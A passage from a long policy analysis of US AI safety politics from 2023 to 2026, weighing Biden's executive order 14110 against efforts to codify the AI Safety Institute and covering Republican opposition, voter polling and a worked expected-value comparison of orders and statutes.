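| Future of AI Innovation Act (2026) | Codify CAISI | Back in the Senate since February 2026 |
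| Obernolte's CAISI bill (2026) | Codify CAISI and authorise $20 million a year | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Codify CAISI, regulate developers, block some state laws | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Require audits and incident reports | In House committees in September 2026 |

Members of Congress have proposed other measures. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Blumenthal that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI, and another from Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that senators from both parties proposed in October to make large AI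 contractors report to the Pentagon. Roll Call found in September that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass.

By then the opposition came from Republican leaders. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Republican Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably in the lame-duck session too. Members of the next Congress want stronger regulation, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026) points out that their bills will have to survive a presidential veto. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation.

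Congress can override a veto, but only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It did so after Trump vetoed the defence bill that carried the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, for reasons unrelated to AI. In December 2024, Biden was still president and would almost certainly have signed an AISI bill. Schumer was one of the bill's sponsors, and he said Johnson was willing to pass AI legislation. Since then, the president and congressional leaders have been less favourable to such a bill.

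### Could earlier or heavier lobbying have changed the result?

The campaign was already broad. With Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on the October letter, another twenty names would have made little difference.

Signing a letter takes a company almost no effort, though, and these companies had many other requests for Congress. A small group whose lobbyists worked on nothing else could have kept raising the AISI bill after the large companies had moved on to taxes or chip subsidies. The Center for AI Policy lobbied full-time on AI with a very small budget, and more money could have paid for more lobbying of this kind.

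Timing was probably a bigger problem than the amount of lobbying. The Senate bill was introduced more than five months after AISI was announced, and the committee took another three months to vote on it. If the committee had approved it in May, supporters would have had the summer to seek a vote in the full Senate, before the election gave Republicans a reason to wait.

A vote in the full Senate would still have been difficult. Any senator can block passage by unanimous consent, so Cruz could have forced a debate, which takes 60 votes to end. The 51 senators on the Democratic side and the four Republicans who eventually sponsored the bill would have made 55. Finding five more Republicans seems possible for a bill that had wide business support and put no duties on companies. But Schumer would have had to give it several days of floor time in an election year, and he preferred to attach AI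 measures to the NDAA. The bill would then have needed a House vote.

Advocates could also have concentrated on the few senators blocking the bill. The October signatories included defence contractors, chipmakers and a retail association, but no prominent conservative campaign group. Cruz had made his objections public in July, so advocates had four months to find people he might listen to or to offer him changes. Young offered to rename the bill only after the attempt had failed. Cruz might have refused anyway, since he risked little by opposing a Biden programme and would soon control the committee.

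A better campaign for the AISI bill would probably have improved its chances without making it likely to pass. The possible gain was still large relative to the cost. Lobbying cost so much less than research that advocates could have paid for a much larger campaign without giving up their work with the White House.

Advocates would still have needed the White House, because Cantwell, Obernolte and the companies were asking Congress to protect an institute that already existed. The October letter described the institute's work as "already underway". Congress had not created such a body on its own, and persuading it to do so would have been harder than persuading it to keep one that had staff and industry support.

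### What would a narrow statute have protected in 2025?

Trump's officials kept AISI, so the most important thing a statute would have protected survived without one. But in December 2024 nobody could be sure that it would survive, nor could they two months later, when job cuts were threatened at NIST. A statute would have guarded against the risk of losing AISI, and the institute's survival doesn't show that this protection was unnecessary.

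The institute's name and mission did change. The Senate bill would have fixed the name "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" in law, so Lutnick would have needed Congress to change it. The House bill left "safety" out of the name but included it in the mission, which would have been more useful to people worried about catastrophic risk. Officials could still have given safety less attention than other parts of the mission, such as security.

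A statute might have helped more in 2026. By November the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House and had recently started doing so. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The 2024 House bill would have made the head of NIST responsible for the centre and required yearly reports to two committees. Congress would at least have had regular information about the centre's budget and goals, and clearer grounds for asking who was in charge. The bill would not have stopped staff from talking to the White House or required them to publish test results.

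A statute also cannot guarantee that an institution keeps working. Congress can underfund it, and a president can neglect or try to dismantle it. In 2025 Trump's administration dismantled USAID, the foreign aid agency, although Congress had established it in a 1998 law. AISI was tiny by comparison, and a hostile secretary could have complied with either bill by keeping a director and a few staff.

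Codifying AISI would not have preserved developers' reporting duty, because neither bill contained it. Nor would it have kept the institute at the centre of national security testing, a role that came from Biden's memorandum, or limited the export-control power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. To preserve the reporting duty, advocates would have needed a law like the FRONTIER Act, and no committee was close to approving one in 2024.

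## Did working with the Biden White House make AI safety partisan?

By late 2024 leading Republicans were treating AI safety as a Democratic project, partly because advocates had worked with Biden's White House. Much of the hostility would probably have existed anyway. The hostility had weakened by 2026, when some of Trump's best-known supporters asked for stricter rules than Biden had imposed.

According to the claim that the strategy backfired, advocates' work with the Biden White House led Republicans to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, so the new administration shut advocates out in 2025. Nobody disputes that advocates worked with Biden's officials, although the same network also worked with Republicans in Congress. It is harder to know what Republicans would have done if advocates had stayed away from the White House.

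### The critics' versions

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, blames Executive Order 14110 itself. He had advised other advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, which an executive order cannot have. In his view, legislators saw going to the president as a way around them. He thinks advocates have to accept a refusal from Congress even when they believe time is short, because legislators will resent any attempt to bypass them. The order needed further laws to do much good, so it was a mistake to annoy the people who would have to pass them.

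Some Republicans and their allies did object to making AI policy by executive order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the party's promise to repeal the order an "unsurprising backlash" in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. Thierer thought the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". But R Street also disliked the order's content, so it would hardly have welcomed a bill with the same provisions.

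Green-Lowe's account also doesn't fit the timing well. Congress had not yet refused anything when Biden signed the order, since Schumer's forums had begun only seven weeks earlier. The later bill to codify AISI had sponsors from both parties, as Green-Lowe recommended, but Cruz still helped stop it. Green-Lowe could answer that the order had already done its damage.

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht argues that Republicans punished AI safety for its ties to the Democrats, but that those ties were too weak for Democrats to defend it. No prominent Democrat campaigned on Biden's AI record, and few protested when Vice President Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris. A cause that belongs firmly to one party can at least expect progress when that party next wins, but Leicht, writing in the first months of Trump's second term, saw little hope of that for AI safety in 2026 or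 2028.

Leicht attributes the partisanship only partly to the White House strategy. In 2023 few politicians understood AI, so the experts who explained it to them could add their own policy advice. By 2025 politicians thought they knew the subject, and a Republican hearing a safety proposal was likely to remember that Democrats had wanted the same thing a year earlier. Leicht adds that strict safety rules are politically risky to support, which gives one party a reason to attack them no matter who proposes them. On this account, a campaign aimed only at Congress would also have run into trouble.

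Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a third version of the criticism in 2026. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of comments on the online forum LessWrong, that AI safety would be much better placed if its supporters had taken a more principled, truth-seeking approach a decade earlier. They would then, he wrote, have been less likely to side with the Democrats and alienate Trump's movement. He was discussing Resolution, an AI alignment organisation, and thought that hiring someone from the political right would now gain it political capital.

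Another commenter replied that AI safety was in a fairly good position, citing the FRONTIER Act, which has a sponsor from each party, and the White House's alarm over Mythos. The commenter expected AI to become partisan by 2028 whatever advocates had done, because almost any prominent issue in American politics does. If so, advocates should try to keep AI out of the headlines and pass bills quietly. The commenter was too optimistic in thinking every faction could support the FRONTIER Act, which had not left committee by September 2026.

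### What Republicans objected to

At a rally in late 2023, within about two months of Biden signing EO 14110, Trump promised to repeal it. Defense One (2024) reports that he also pledged to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party (2024) repeated the repeal promise in its platform on 8 July 2024. The platform has only two sentences on AI. One promises to repeal a "dangerous" order that "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and the other supports AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Neither mentions testing, AISI or catastrophic risk.

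The best evidence that Republican hostility to the order extended to the people who had helped with it is a letter Cruz sent to RAND on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz presented AI regulation as the next stage of what he called the administration's censorship of social media, and described NIST's safety standards as "woke". He linked RAND to the alleged censorship through work unrelated to frontier models, including two contracts in 2021 and 2022 to study false information for the Department of Homeland Security.

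Cruz then listed the rest of the network: Open Philanthropy's grants, Horizon's fellowships, and Jason Matheny's seats on Horizon's board and on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He also complained that the order would protect established AI companies, and that leaders of these organisations and companies were funding Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

Some of this was wrong. Open Philanthropy was not "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Cruz also wrote that officials could monitor every company even considering developing an AI model, but the reporting duty applied only to very large models and computing clusters. The letter appeared less than eight weeks before an election, and Cruz had a strong incentive to make the network look sinister.

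Even so, a Republican congressional aide who trusted the letter would have concluded that RAND, Open Philanthropy and Horizon were working with the Democrats to control speech. If RAND had not helped with the order, Cruz could still have attacked its research on misinformation, but he would have had much less reason to connect that research with AI safety.

Vance made similar complaints in Paris on 11 February 2025. In Roll Call's transcript of the speech, *Remarks* (2025), he warns that too much regulation could kill a new industry, and suggests that large companies are asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. He also promises to keep American AI free from "ideological bias", and mocks image generators that depicted George Washington as black. Vance aimed much of the speech at European rules on privacy and online content. But The Journal reported that he also criticised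 Biden's administration for being too afraid of risk, and made fun of a speech Harris gave at the first AI safety summit in 2023.

These objections were mostly about speech, bias and competition, not whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Advocates had helped make the competition complaint easier to raise, because the company commitments of July 2023 made it easy to portray safety as a private arrangement between Democrats and big business.

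### Would the order have been partisan without them?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, blamed Republican hostility to AI safety on Biden's habit of combining AI risk with the rest of his programme. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in Hyperdimensional shortly after the 2024 election, called this approach "everything is everything". Ball's main example was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which suggests that companies consult environmental groups, among many others, about how to balance values such as equity and the health of the planet. He argued that such documents had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, and that some wanted to abolish AISI.

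If Ball is right, AI safety suffered mainly from its association with the other policies in Biden's executive order, over which advocates had little control. Even without RAND, Bruce Reed's team would almost certainly have written a broad order that also covered civil rights, privacy and workers. Republicans would still have found those parts left-wing, and Trump would still have had an order to repeal. The main difference might have been a weaker section 4, which covered reporting and testing.

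So the advocates' involvement probably did little to make the order partisan, but it did more to make the advocates seem partisan, because it tied their organisations to a document that Republicans already disliked for other reasons. They could have reduced this risk by criticising the parts of Biden's programme unrelated to catastrophic risk, or by finding Republicans to endorse section 4 publicly. But they might have lost their influence over the order if they had criticised the White House, and few Republicans would have wanted to praise part of it a year before an election.

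Trump kept Biden's 2022 chip controls and did not revoke Biden's order on data centres until July 2025. Even the national security memorandum, which gave AISI a central role, lasted more than sixteen months under Trump. A connection with Biden was therefore not enough to make Trump revoke a measure. Measures that served national security or economic growth were more likely to survive than those Republicans could describe as controlling speech or business.

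### Regulation, money and California

Republicans had reasons to oppose AI safety rules regardless of what safety advocates did. The party's 2024 platform promises to cut regulations throughout the economy, cancel Biden's electric vehicle rules and end what it calls a Democratic crackdown on cryptocurrency. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech for rejecting precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed Vance's turn away from treating AI mainly as a safety issue. Such groups would have opposed binding rules from any president.

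Green-Lowe accepts part of this explanation. He describes Republican opposition as partly hostility to regulation and partly a wish to reject Biden's administration publicly. Dislike of regulation alone would not explain why Cruz complained about "woke" standards, or why the platform called the order left-wing as well as bad for innovation.

Opposition also came from technology investors. In December 2023, according to TIME, Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, criticised efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D". The order's reporting threshold was measured in FLOPs, or computing operations. Horowitz promised that the firm would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who did not. Trump said in June 2024 that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. The following month, Fortune (2024) noted that Vance's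 views on AI reflected his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit its regulation.

Trump had promised to repeal the order months before he mentioned that $12 million, so the money is unlikely to explain the original promise. It may help explain why the administration kept the same position in 2025. The investors' influence is also somewhat connected to the advocates' strategy, because Horowitz was partly reacting to the threshold in Biden's order. But the same investors would probably have fought a bill containing that threshold.

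California's SB 1047 supports that guess. The bill, which did not depend on the White House, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. Investors campaigned hard against it, and the state's Democratic governor vetoed it in September 2024. Leicht argues that an advocate's position on SB 1047, which could be found with one internet search, was enough to discredit that person with many policymakers. Part of the advocates' reputation therefore came from pursuing legislation, which critics of executive orders usually recommend.

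### How far did the doors close in 2025?

In the first year of Trump's term, advocates had little success influencing the White House. But Green-Lowe, who was still meeting Republican congressional staff in 2025, found that they did not oppose reducing catastrophic risks from AI and were waiting to learn the administration's official position. This is one lobbyist's experience, and aides have reasons to be polite to visitors, but it suggests that Republican opposition depended more on a few senior people than on a settled view across the party.

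Ball had argued in November 2024 that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He thought they might support a narrow programme in which the government hired good scientists, studied the dangers and worked with the leading companies. Trump had expressed worries about AI in interviews and was close to Elon Musk, who had warned about it for years. Trump's daughter Ivanka had promoted *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the approach of superhuman AI. Ball said he was describing an opportunity rather than making a prediction, and that seizing it would take effort and probably compromise.

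For more than a year the White House did little with the opportunity. Then Mythos alarmed officials, and the administration adopted something close to Ball's programme, with voluntary agreements and tests focused on national security. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) describes the June 2026 order as the first of Trump's AI orders to give the government a role in assessing the security capabilities of advanced models. If Republicans had rejected AI safety mainly because of Biden, a new model should not have changed their minds so quickly. The association with Biden may still have set advocates back by the fifteen months before Mythos, a long time when AI is improving fast.

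Trump's supporters had begun to disagree about AI well before then. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split in 2025 between technology investors and their allies, including Cruz, and populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The populists helped defeat a plan to block state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. They worried about jobs, the power of technology companies and children using chatbots. Some religious conservatives also objected to any attempt to build something greater than the human mind.

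The industry saw this as a threat. In August 2025 Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million to two political funds to oppose candidates sceptical of AI, according to Woolf. For advocates, the split was promising but unreliable, because a politician who mainly wants to protect children from chatbots can be satisfied with a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

In May 2026, Bannon appealed to Trump about catastrophic risk from AI in a letter signed by more than 60 of the president's allies. In the letter, which Axios published on 18 May, the signatories warned that powerful AI might soon help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure, and compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation. They wanted the government to test the most dangerous models and approve them before release. This went further than anything Biden had ordered, because EO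 14110 let companies decide whether to release their models.

Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* reports that the conservative group Humans First organised the letter and that many of the signatories were pastors. The letter also had some ties to the older AI safety movement. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours caution, as signatories. These ties make the letter weaker evidence of a spontaneous change on the right, but it is still good evidence that advocates could find conservative partners when they looked for them, even after their work with Biden.

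The White House did not grant the letter's main request. Axios reported that most people there still favoured light regulation, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Two weeks later Trump signed an order that made testing voluntary.

On 11 May, ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also commended the administration's reported plan to screen frontier models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed Trump's order in June and asked for compulsory reviews that could block a release. Advocates could therefore support the administration in public, but there is no public sign that either group had the kind of access RAND had in 2023.

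### Did voters divide along party lines?

Republican voters did not follow their leaders in treating AI regulation as a Democratic cause. In a January 2024 poll cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 71 per cent of Republicans preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran that poll, the June 2024 poll that TIME reported and the June 2026 poll that the Star-Telegram reported. AIPI favours regulation, so it may choose questions that encourage agreement.

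Other pollsters found similar results. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 survey in which researchers expected the parties to disagree about strict government regulation but found that they did not. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) and a Fox News poll (2026) also show majority support in both parties.

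| Date | Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Prefer a careful approach to being first with very powerful AI | 75% | 75% | TIME |
| 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% | Cobb County Courier |
| March 2026 | Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% | Axios |
| May 2026 | Put protecting the public interest first | 77% | 83% | Fox News |
| June 2026 | Support a formal review of models before release | 64% | 76% | Star-Telegram |

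The poll questions differ too much to show a trend, and small changes in wording affect the answers. In Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026), 72 per cent of voters in each party wanted compulsory safety tests before release. That survey had 1,007 respondents, the same number as AIPI's June poll, so the two may be the same poll.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in 2023, the year of Biden's order, about 59 per cent of Republicans were more concerned, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. Republicans were therefore the more worried party while advocates were working with Biden, and their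 concern had fallen by the time Trump was back in office.

That decline could mean that some Republicans were taking their cue from the president. Trust in the government seems to work the same way. In March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. These results suggest that voters respond to whoever is in power. They do not suggest a lasting Republican objection to AI safety.

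Agreement among voters does not force politicians to act. Leicht points out that people support AI safety when pollsters ask, but rarely name it among the issues that matter most to them. Republican leaders could therefore oppose safety rules in 2025 without losing many votes. Cruz's letter could also do harm even if hardly any voters heard of it, because politicians and their staff decide which experts to invite to hearings.

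The prediction that prominence will make AI partisan has not come true for regulation itself, but the parties are starting to disagree about related questions. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred it to act alone. In a Harris poll of companies' reputations, reported by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and twelve points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia and Meta also grew, while Anthropic's gap was one point. The industry's closeness to Trump probably explains Republicans' growing warmth towards most of these companies better than anything advocates did under Biden.

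## Was the choice reasonable on what was known in 2023 and 2024?

Helping with EO 14110 was a reasonable choice in 2023, because Biden was willing to sign an order and Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. Advocates' choices in 2024 are harder to defend, because by then Trump had promised to repeal the order and advocates still had time to do more to protect what they had won. To judge either year fairly, we have to set aside Trump's victory and ask how long people could have expected an order, an agency or a law to last.

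### How long do executive orders last?

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in force. In Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee of George Mason University counted 4,244 orders from Truman to Obama and found that later presidents had reversed 508 of them, or about 12 per cent. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on why presidents change earlier orders, reports that presidents later revoked 31 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and altered half in some way. One likely reason for the gap is that Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once in 1986, mostly because they were obsolete. Pfiffner and Lee seem to have left most of these out, since no president in their count reversed more than 64.

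Either figure would have been a poor basis for forecasting whether EO 14110 would survive, because most executive orders are routine. Both imply at least a two-in-three chance of survival, but Pfiffner and Lee point out that only a few orders really set policy, and that those few keep changing.

A better comparison is with orders on which the parties openly disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* follows one example. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Each of the three acted within weeks of taking office.

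Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, found that executive orders tend to last longer if the president issued them while the other party controlled part of Congress, perhaps because the president had to moderate them. They also last longer if a statute clearly authorizes them. These findings were mildly encouraging for EO 14110, because Republicans held the House when Biden signed it and its reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act.

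However, Republicans disputed that use of the Act, so the order was more like the union notice than a typical order. Thrower notes in a later article for general readers, *Trump's executive orders can make change*, that new presidents often reverse their opponents' orders.

Revoking an order does not always undo its results. In 2015 Obama made police forces return some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the military had already scrapped much of the equipment. Parts of EO 14110 also had effects that revocation would not undo, but the reporting duty did nothing unless companies kept sending reports. An October 2024 article in Tech Policy Press predicted that repeal would mainly affect the order's long-term goals, because agencies were already completing the tasks with deadlines.

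### Would a statute have protected AISI?

Federal agencies are much less permanent than people often assume. The best evidence is Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which follows 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 251 of them, or 59 per cent. (The article gives 62 per cent, which does not match its own count.)

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it and its functions disappeared, or if its name, location and functions all changed. AISI survived by this rule when it became CAISI, because it stayed inside NIST and kept testing models.

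Lewis then estimated how an agency's origins and the political situation affected its risk of termination in any given year:

- Agencies created by statute had about half the risk of those created by executive action.
- A president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began raised the risk by about 67 per cent.
- The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

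AISI began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress. Roughly, these estimates suggest that if Republicans won the White House and both chambers, the second and third effects would together make its risk a little over three times as high. Even with a statute, its risk under Trump would have been about 1.6 times what it was under Biden without one.

Even this may overstate how much a statute would have helped. Congress tends to create agencies that already have broad support, and that support may protect them as much as the law does, so writing an existing body into law would not necessarily halve its risk. Lewis also left out small offices and research institutions, so AISI might not have qualified for the study at all. In a 1976 study, Herbert Kaufman found no difference between agencies created by statute and by executive action. Lewis argues that Kaufman's sample favoured long-lived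 agencies, but Kaufman studied bodies inside cabinet departments, which is where AISI was.

### Laws can lose their force too

Later Congresses also cut, change or end programmes that earlier ones created. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a study by the political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell of all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Cuts, changes and eliminations were very common, and more so when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Many programmes ended in the first year of Reagan's presidency, for instance.

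An AI law passed in 2024 would have faced part of this risk. Republicans already held the House, so the Senate was the only chamber likely to change hands, and a law with sponsors from both parties would still have had some supporters in the new majority.

Even the well-known Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law, had parts that Congress or the courts later repealed or scaled back, including some that never took effect. Scheffler (2024) attributes this partly to trade-offs between getting the law enacted and making it hard to undo. Supporters of the AISI bills faced the same trade-off. A bill with no dedicated money and no powers over companies was easier to pass, but it would also have been easier for a hostile administration to deny funding to or ignore.

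The foreign aid agency USAID is a more extreme case. President Kennedy set it up by executive order in 1961, and its 1998 statute was still in force in 2025. That year the Trump administration cancelled more than four-fifths of its programmes within two months, then moved the rest to the State Department. Advocates in 2023 could not have known this would happen, so they had more reason to trust statutes than we do now. But Lewis's article was already two decades old, and it was reason enough not to treat a statute as permanent.

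### What people knew about the election

When Biden signed the order, a year before the election, polls showed Biden and Trump roughly level. Trump became the favourite for part of the following summer, but on the eve of the vote the main statistical forecasts gave him and Kamala Harris nearly equal chances. Anyone planning AI policy in this period should have put the chance of a Trump victory at around one in two.

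Within about two months of the order's signing, advocates also knew that Trump had promised to repeal it if he won. Those who helped draft it in the summer of 2023 did so before he made that promise. From the end of 2023, though, the order's chance of surviving was little better than the Democrats' chance of winning the 2024 election.

People who followed AI policy saw this at the time. Turner Lee and Malamud warned of it less than three months after the signing and recommended starting with small bills that both parties could support, such as one to create a national commission on AI.

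Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra likewise warned in a RAND paper on AI and misinformation that the order "could be overturned by a new president". According to Cruz's letter on the Senate Commerce Committee website, the paper is dated 16 April 2024, less than six months after the order was signed.

This makes it hard to argue that revocation surprised the people closest to the order. But the paper had no plan to save the order's provisions on catastrophic risk. It suggested measures including rules on how AI platforms moderate content and liability for developers over what their models produce. Republicans who already saw the order as a threat to free speech would have disliked those ideas even more than model testing.

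After the election, observers were confident that Trump would repeal most of the order but far less sure about everything else. Mintz's *AI Under a Second Trump Administration* expected him to repeal most or all of it, possibly on his first day, but thought the parts on national security might survive. The law firm also pointed out that Trump's allies disagreed about AI. Vance opposed regulation, while Elon Musk had supported California's AI safety bill. The Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024), published two days after the vote, predicted that the new administration would radically scale back the executive branch's work on best practices for AI companies. CAISI's later record suggests this was too pessimistic.

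### Beliefs about how soon powerful AI would arrive

How much all this mattered depended on when advocates expected the danger. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' combined answers implied a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Some people close to the leading companies expected change much sooner. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

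If Aschenbrenner was right, a measure that worked in 2024 could matter a lot, even if it ended in January 2025. Someone who expected powerful AI in the 2040s would have seen little value in an order that might not outlast one president. Advocates' views ranged widely between these two, so they could agree that the order was fragile and still disagree about whether it was worth having.

### A worked example

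A fair comparison between the order and a hypothetical statute uses the length of time people in October 2023 could have expected the order to last. Using the fifteen months it actually lasted relies on hindsight, because nobody knew then that it would end so soon. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the order's first period in force.

Suppose the order does 1 unit of good for each year it is in force. It runs for 1.23 years, from the signing to the inauguration in January 2025. A Democratic president would then keep it and Trump would revoke it, so if the election odds are even, it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting four more years. Its expected value is 1.23 + (0.5 × 4), or 3.23 units.

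Now suppose advocates try for a statute instead, and Congress passes it with probability *p*. The statute takes effect in January 2025 and runs for the same four years. It works fully under a Democratic president and does 4 units of good, but under Trump officials enforce it half-heartedly and it does 2. The average is 3 units, so the attempt is worth 3*p*.

If the statute is only as strong as the order, the order comes out ahead, 3.23 to 3, even when Congress is certain to pass the statute. This is because the statute's greater durability does not make up for its later start.

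But a statute can do more than an order. It could, for example, let officials block the release of a dangerous model, which EO 14110 did not. If the statute does four times as much good per year, the attempt is worth 12*p*, which is more than the order is worth if *p* is above about 27 per cent. The chance that Congress would regulate developers was far lower than that in 2024, when no committee was close to approving such a law.

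### How sensitive is the result?

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns give the minimum chance of passing at which a statute would beat the order.

| Assumption changed | Value of the order | Chance needed by an equally strong statute | Chance needed by a statute four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | Over 100% | 27% |
| Trump has a 30% chance of winning | 4.03 | Over 100% | 30% |
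| Trump has a 70% chance of winning | 2.43 | 93% | 23% |
| A quarter of the order's effect outlasts its revocation | 3.73 | Over 100% | 31% |
| Trump can make the statute useless | 3.23 | Over 100% | 40% |
| Only benefits before January 2026 count | 1.73 | Over 100% | 58% |
| Benefits before January 2025 do not count | 2.00 | 67% | 17% |
| Benefits count until January 2033 | 4.23 | 70% | 18% |

Raising Trump's assumed chance of winning the election from 30 to 70 per cent lowers the bar for the stronger statute only from 30 to 23 per cent, because a Trump victory damages the statute as well as the order. If Trump could make a statute useless, as the USAID case suggests a president sometimes can, the bar rises to 40 per cent.

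The timing of the benefits matters much more. Someone who counted only benefits from the next two years or so would need a 58 per cent chance of passing even the stronger statute. Counting benefits until 2033 lowers that to 18 per cent, assuming that the 2028 election is also evenly balanced and that nobody restores the order after a president revokes it.

General-purpose models began to cross the order's computing threshold only after Trump revoked it. Advocates could have partly foreseen this, so they may have overvalued the order's early start. But even in the row that ignores benefits before January 2025, a strong statute would have needed about a one-in-six chance of passing to be the better choice.

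### Seeking an order and a law at the same time

Advocates could also ask for both the order and the stronger statute. Suppose the statute replaces the order if Congress passes it, and the order's survival otherwise depends on the election. If the statute has a 20 per cent chance of passing, pursuing both is worth 5.23 units, compared with 3.23 for the order alone and 2.4 for the statute alone. Pursuing both is clearly best if advocates have enough staff to do both properly.

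This changes if the order makes Congress less willing to act. In R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Adam Thierer argues that it did, by making AI a partisan issue and disrupting progress towards a bipartisan law. Suppose the statute would have had a 40 per cent chance of passing without the order. Giving up the order would then have been the better choice only if the order cut that chance to below about 16 per cent.

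If the statute had only a 20 per cent chance before any backlash, the order alone was worth more than the attempt at a statute, so no backlash could have made it worthwhile to give up the order. Thierer's argument works only if Congress, before Biden acted, was fairly likely to pass a strong law. The backlash was also probably smaller than it would have to be for his argument to hold, since much of the Republican hostility had other causes.

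A modest bill like those to codify AISI works more like insurance. If it is only as strong as the order, it adds nothing under a friendly president, who would have kept the order, but under a hostile one it saves half the benefit for four years, which is 2 units. Since a hostile president has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the bill is worth 1 unit if certain to pass, and 0.3 if it has a 30 per cent chance. That is less than a tenth of the order's value, but the campaign for the bill also took few resources.

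### What the advocates' own work could change

The example so far attributes the order's full value to advocates, which overstates their contribution because the White House would almost certainly have issued an order without them. If that order would have been two-thirds as valuable, the advocates' contribution was worth a third of 3.23, or about 1.08 units.

To achieve as much by working on Congress instead, the same people would have had to raise the chance of the stronger statute by about ten percentage points. That would have been very difficult in the summer of 2023, before Schumer had held the first forum. A few well-placed people could strengthen an order that the White House was already writing, whereas a statute needed hundreds of votes. On this comparison, a small group with friends in the White House was right to work through them.

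The case for putting new money and staff into work with Congress was stronger in January 2024 than it had been six months earlier, even though Congress was still unlikely to pass a strong law. Once Biden had signed the executive order, advocates could no longer improve its text, so further work with the executive branch mostly meant helping agencies carry it out. The threat to the order was also clearer by then.

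### One election threatened everything

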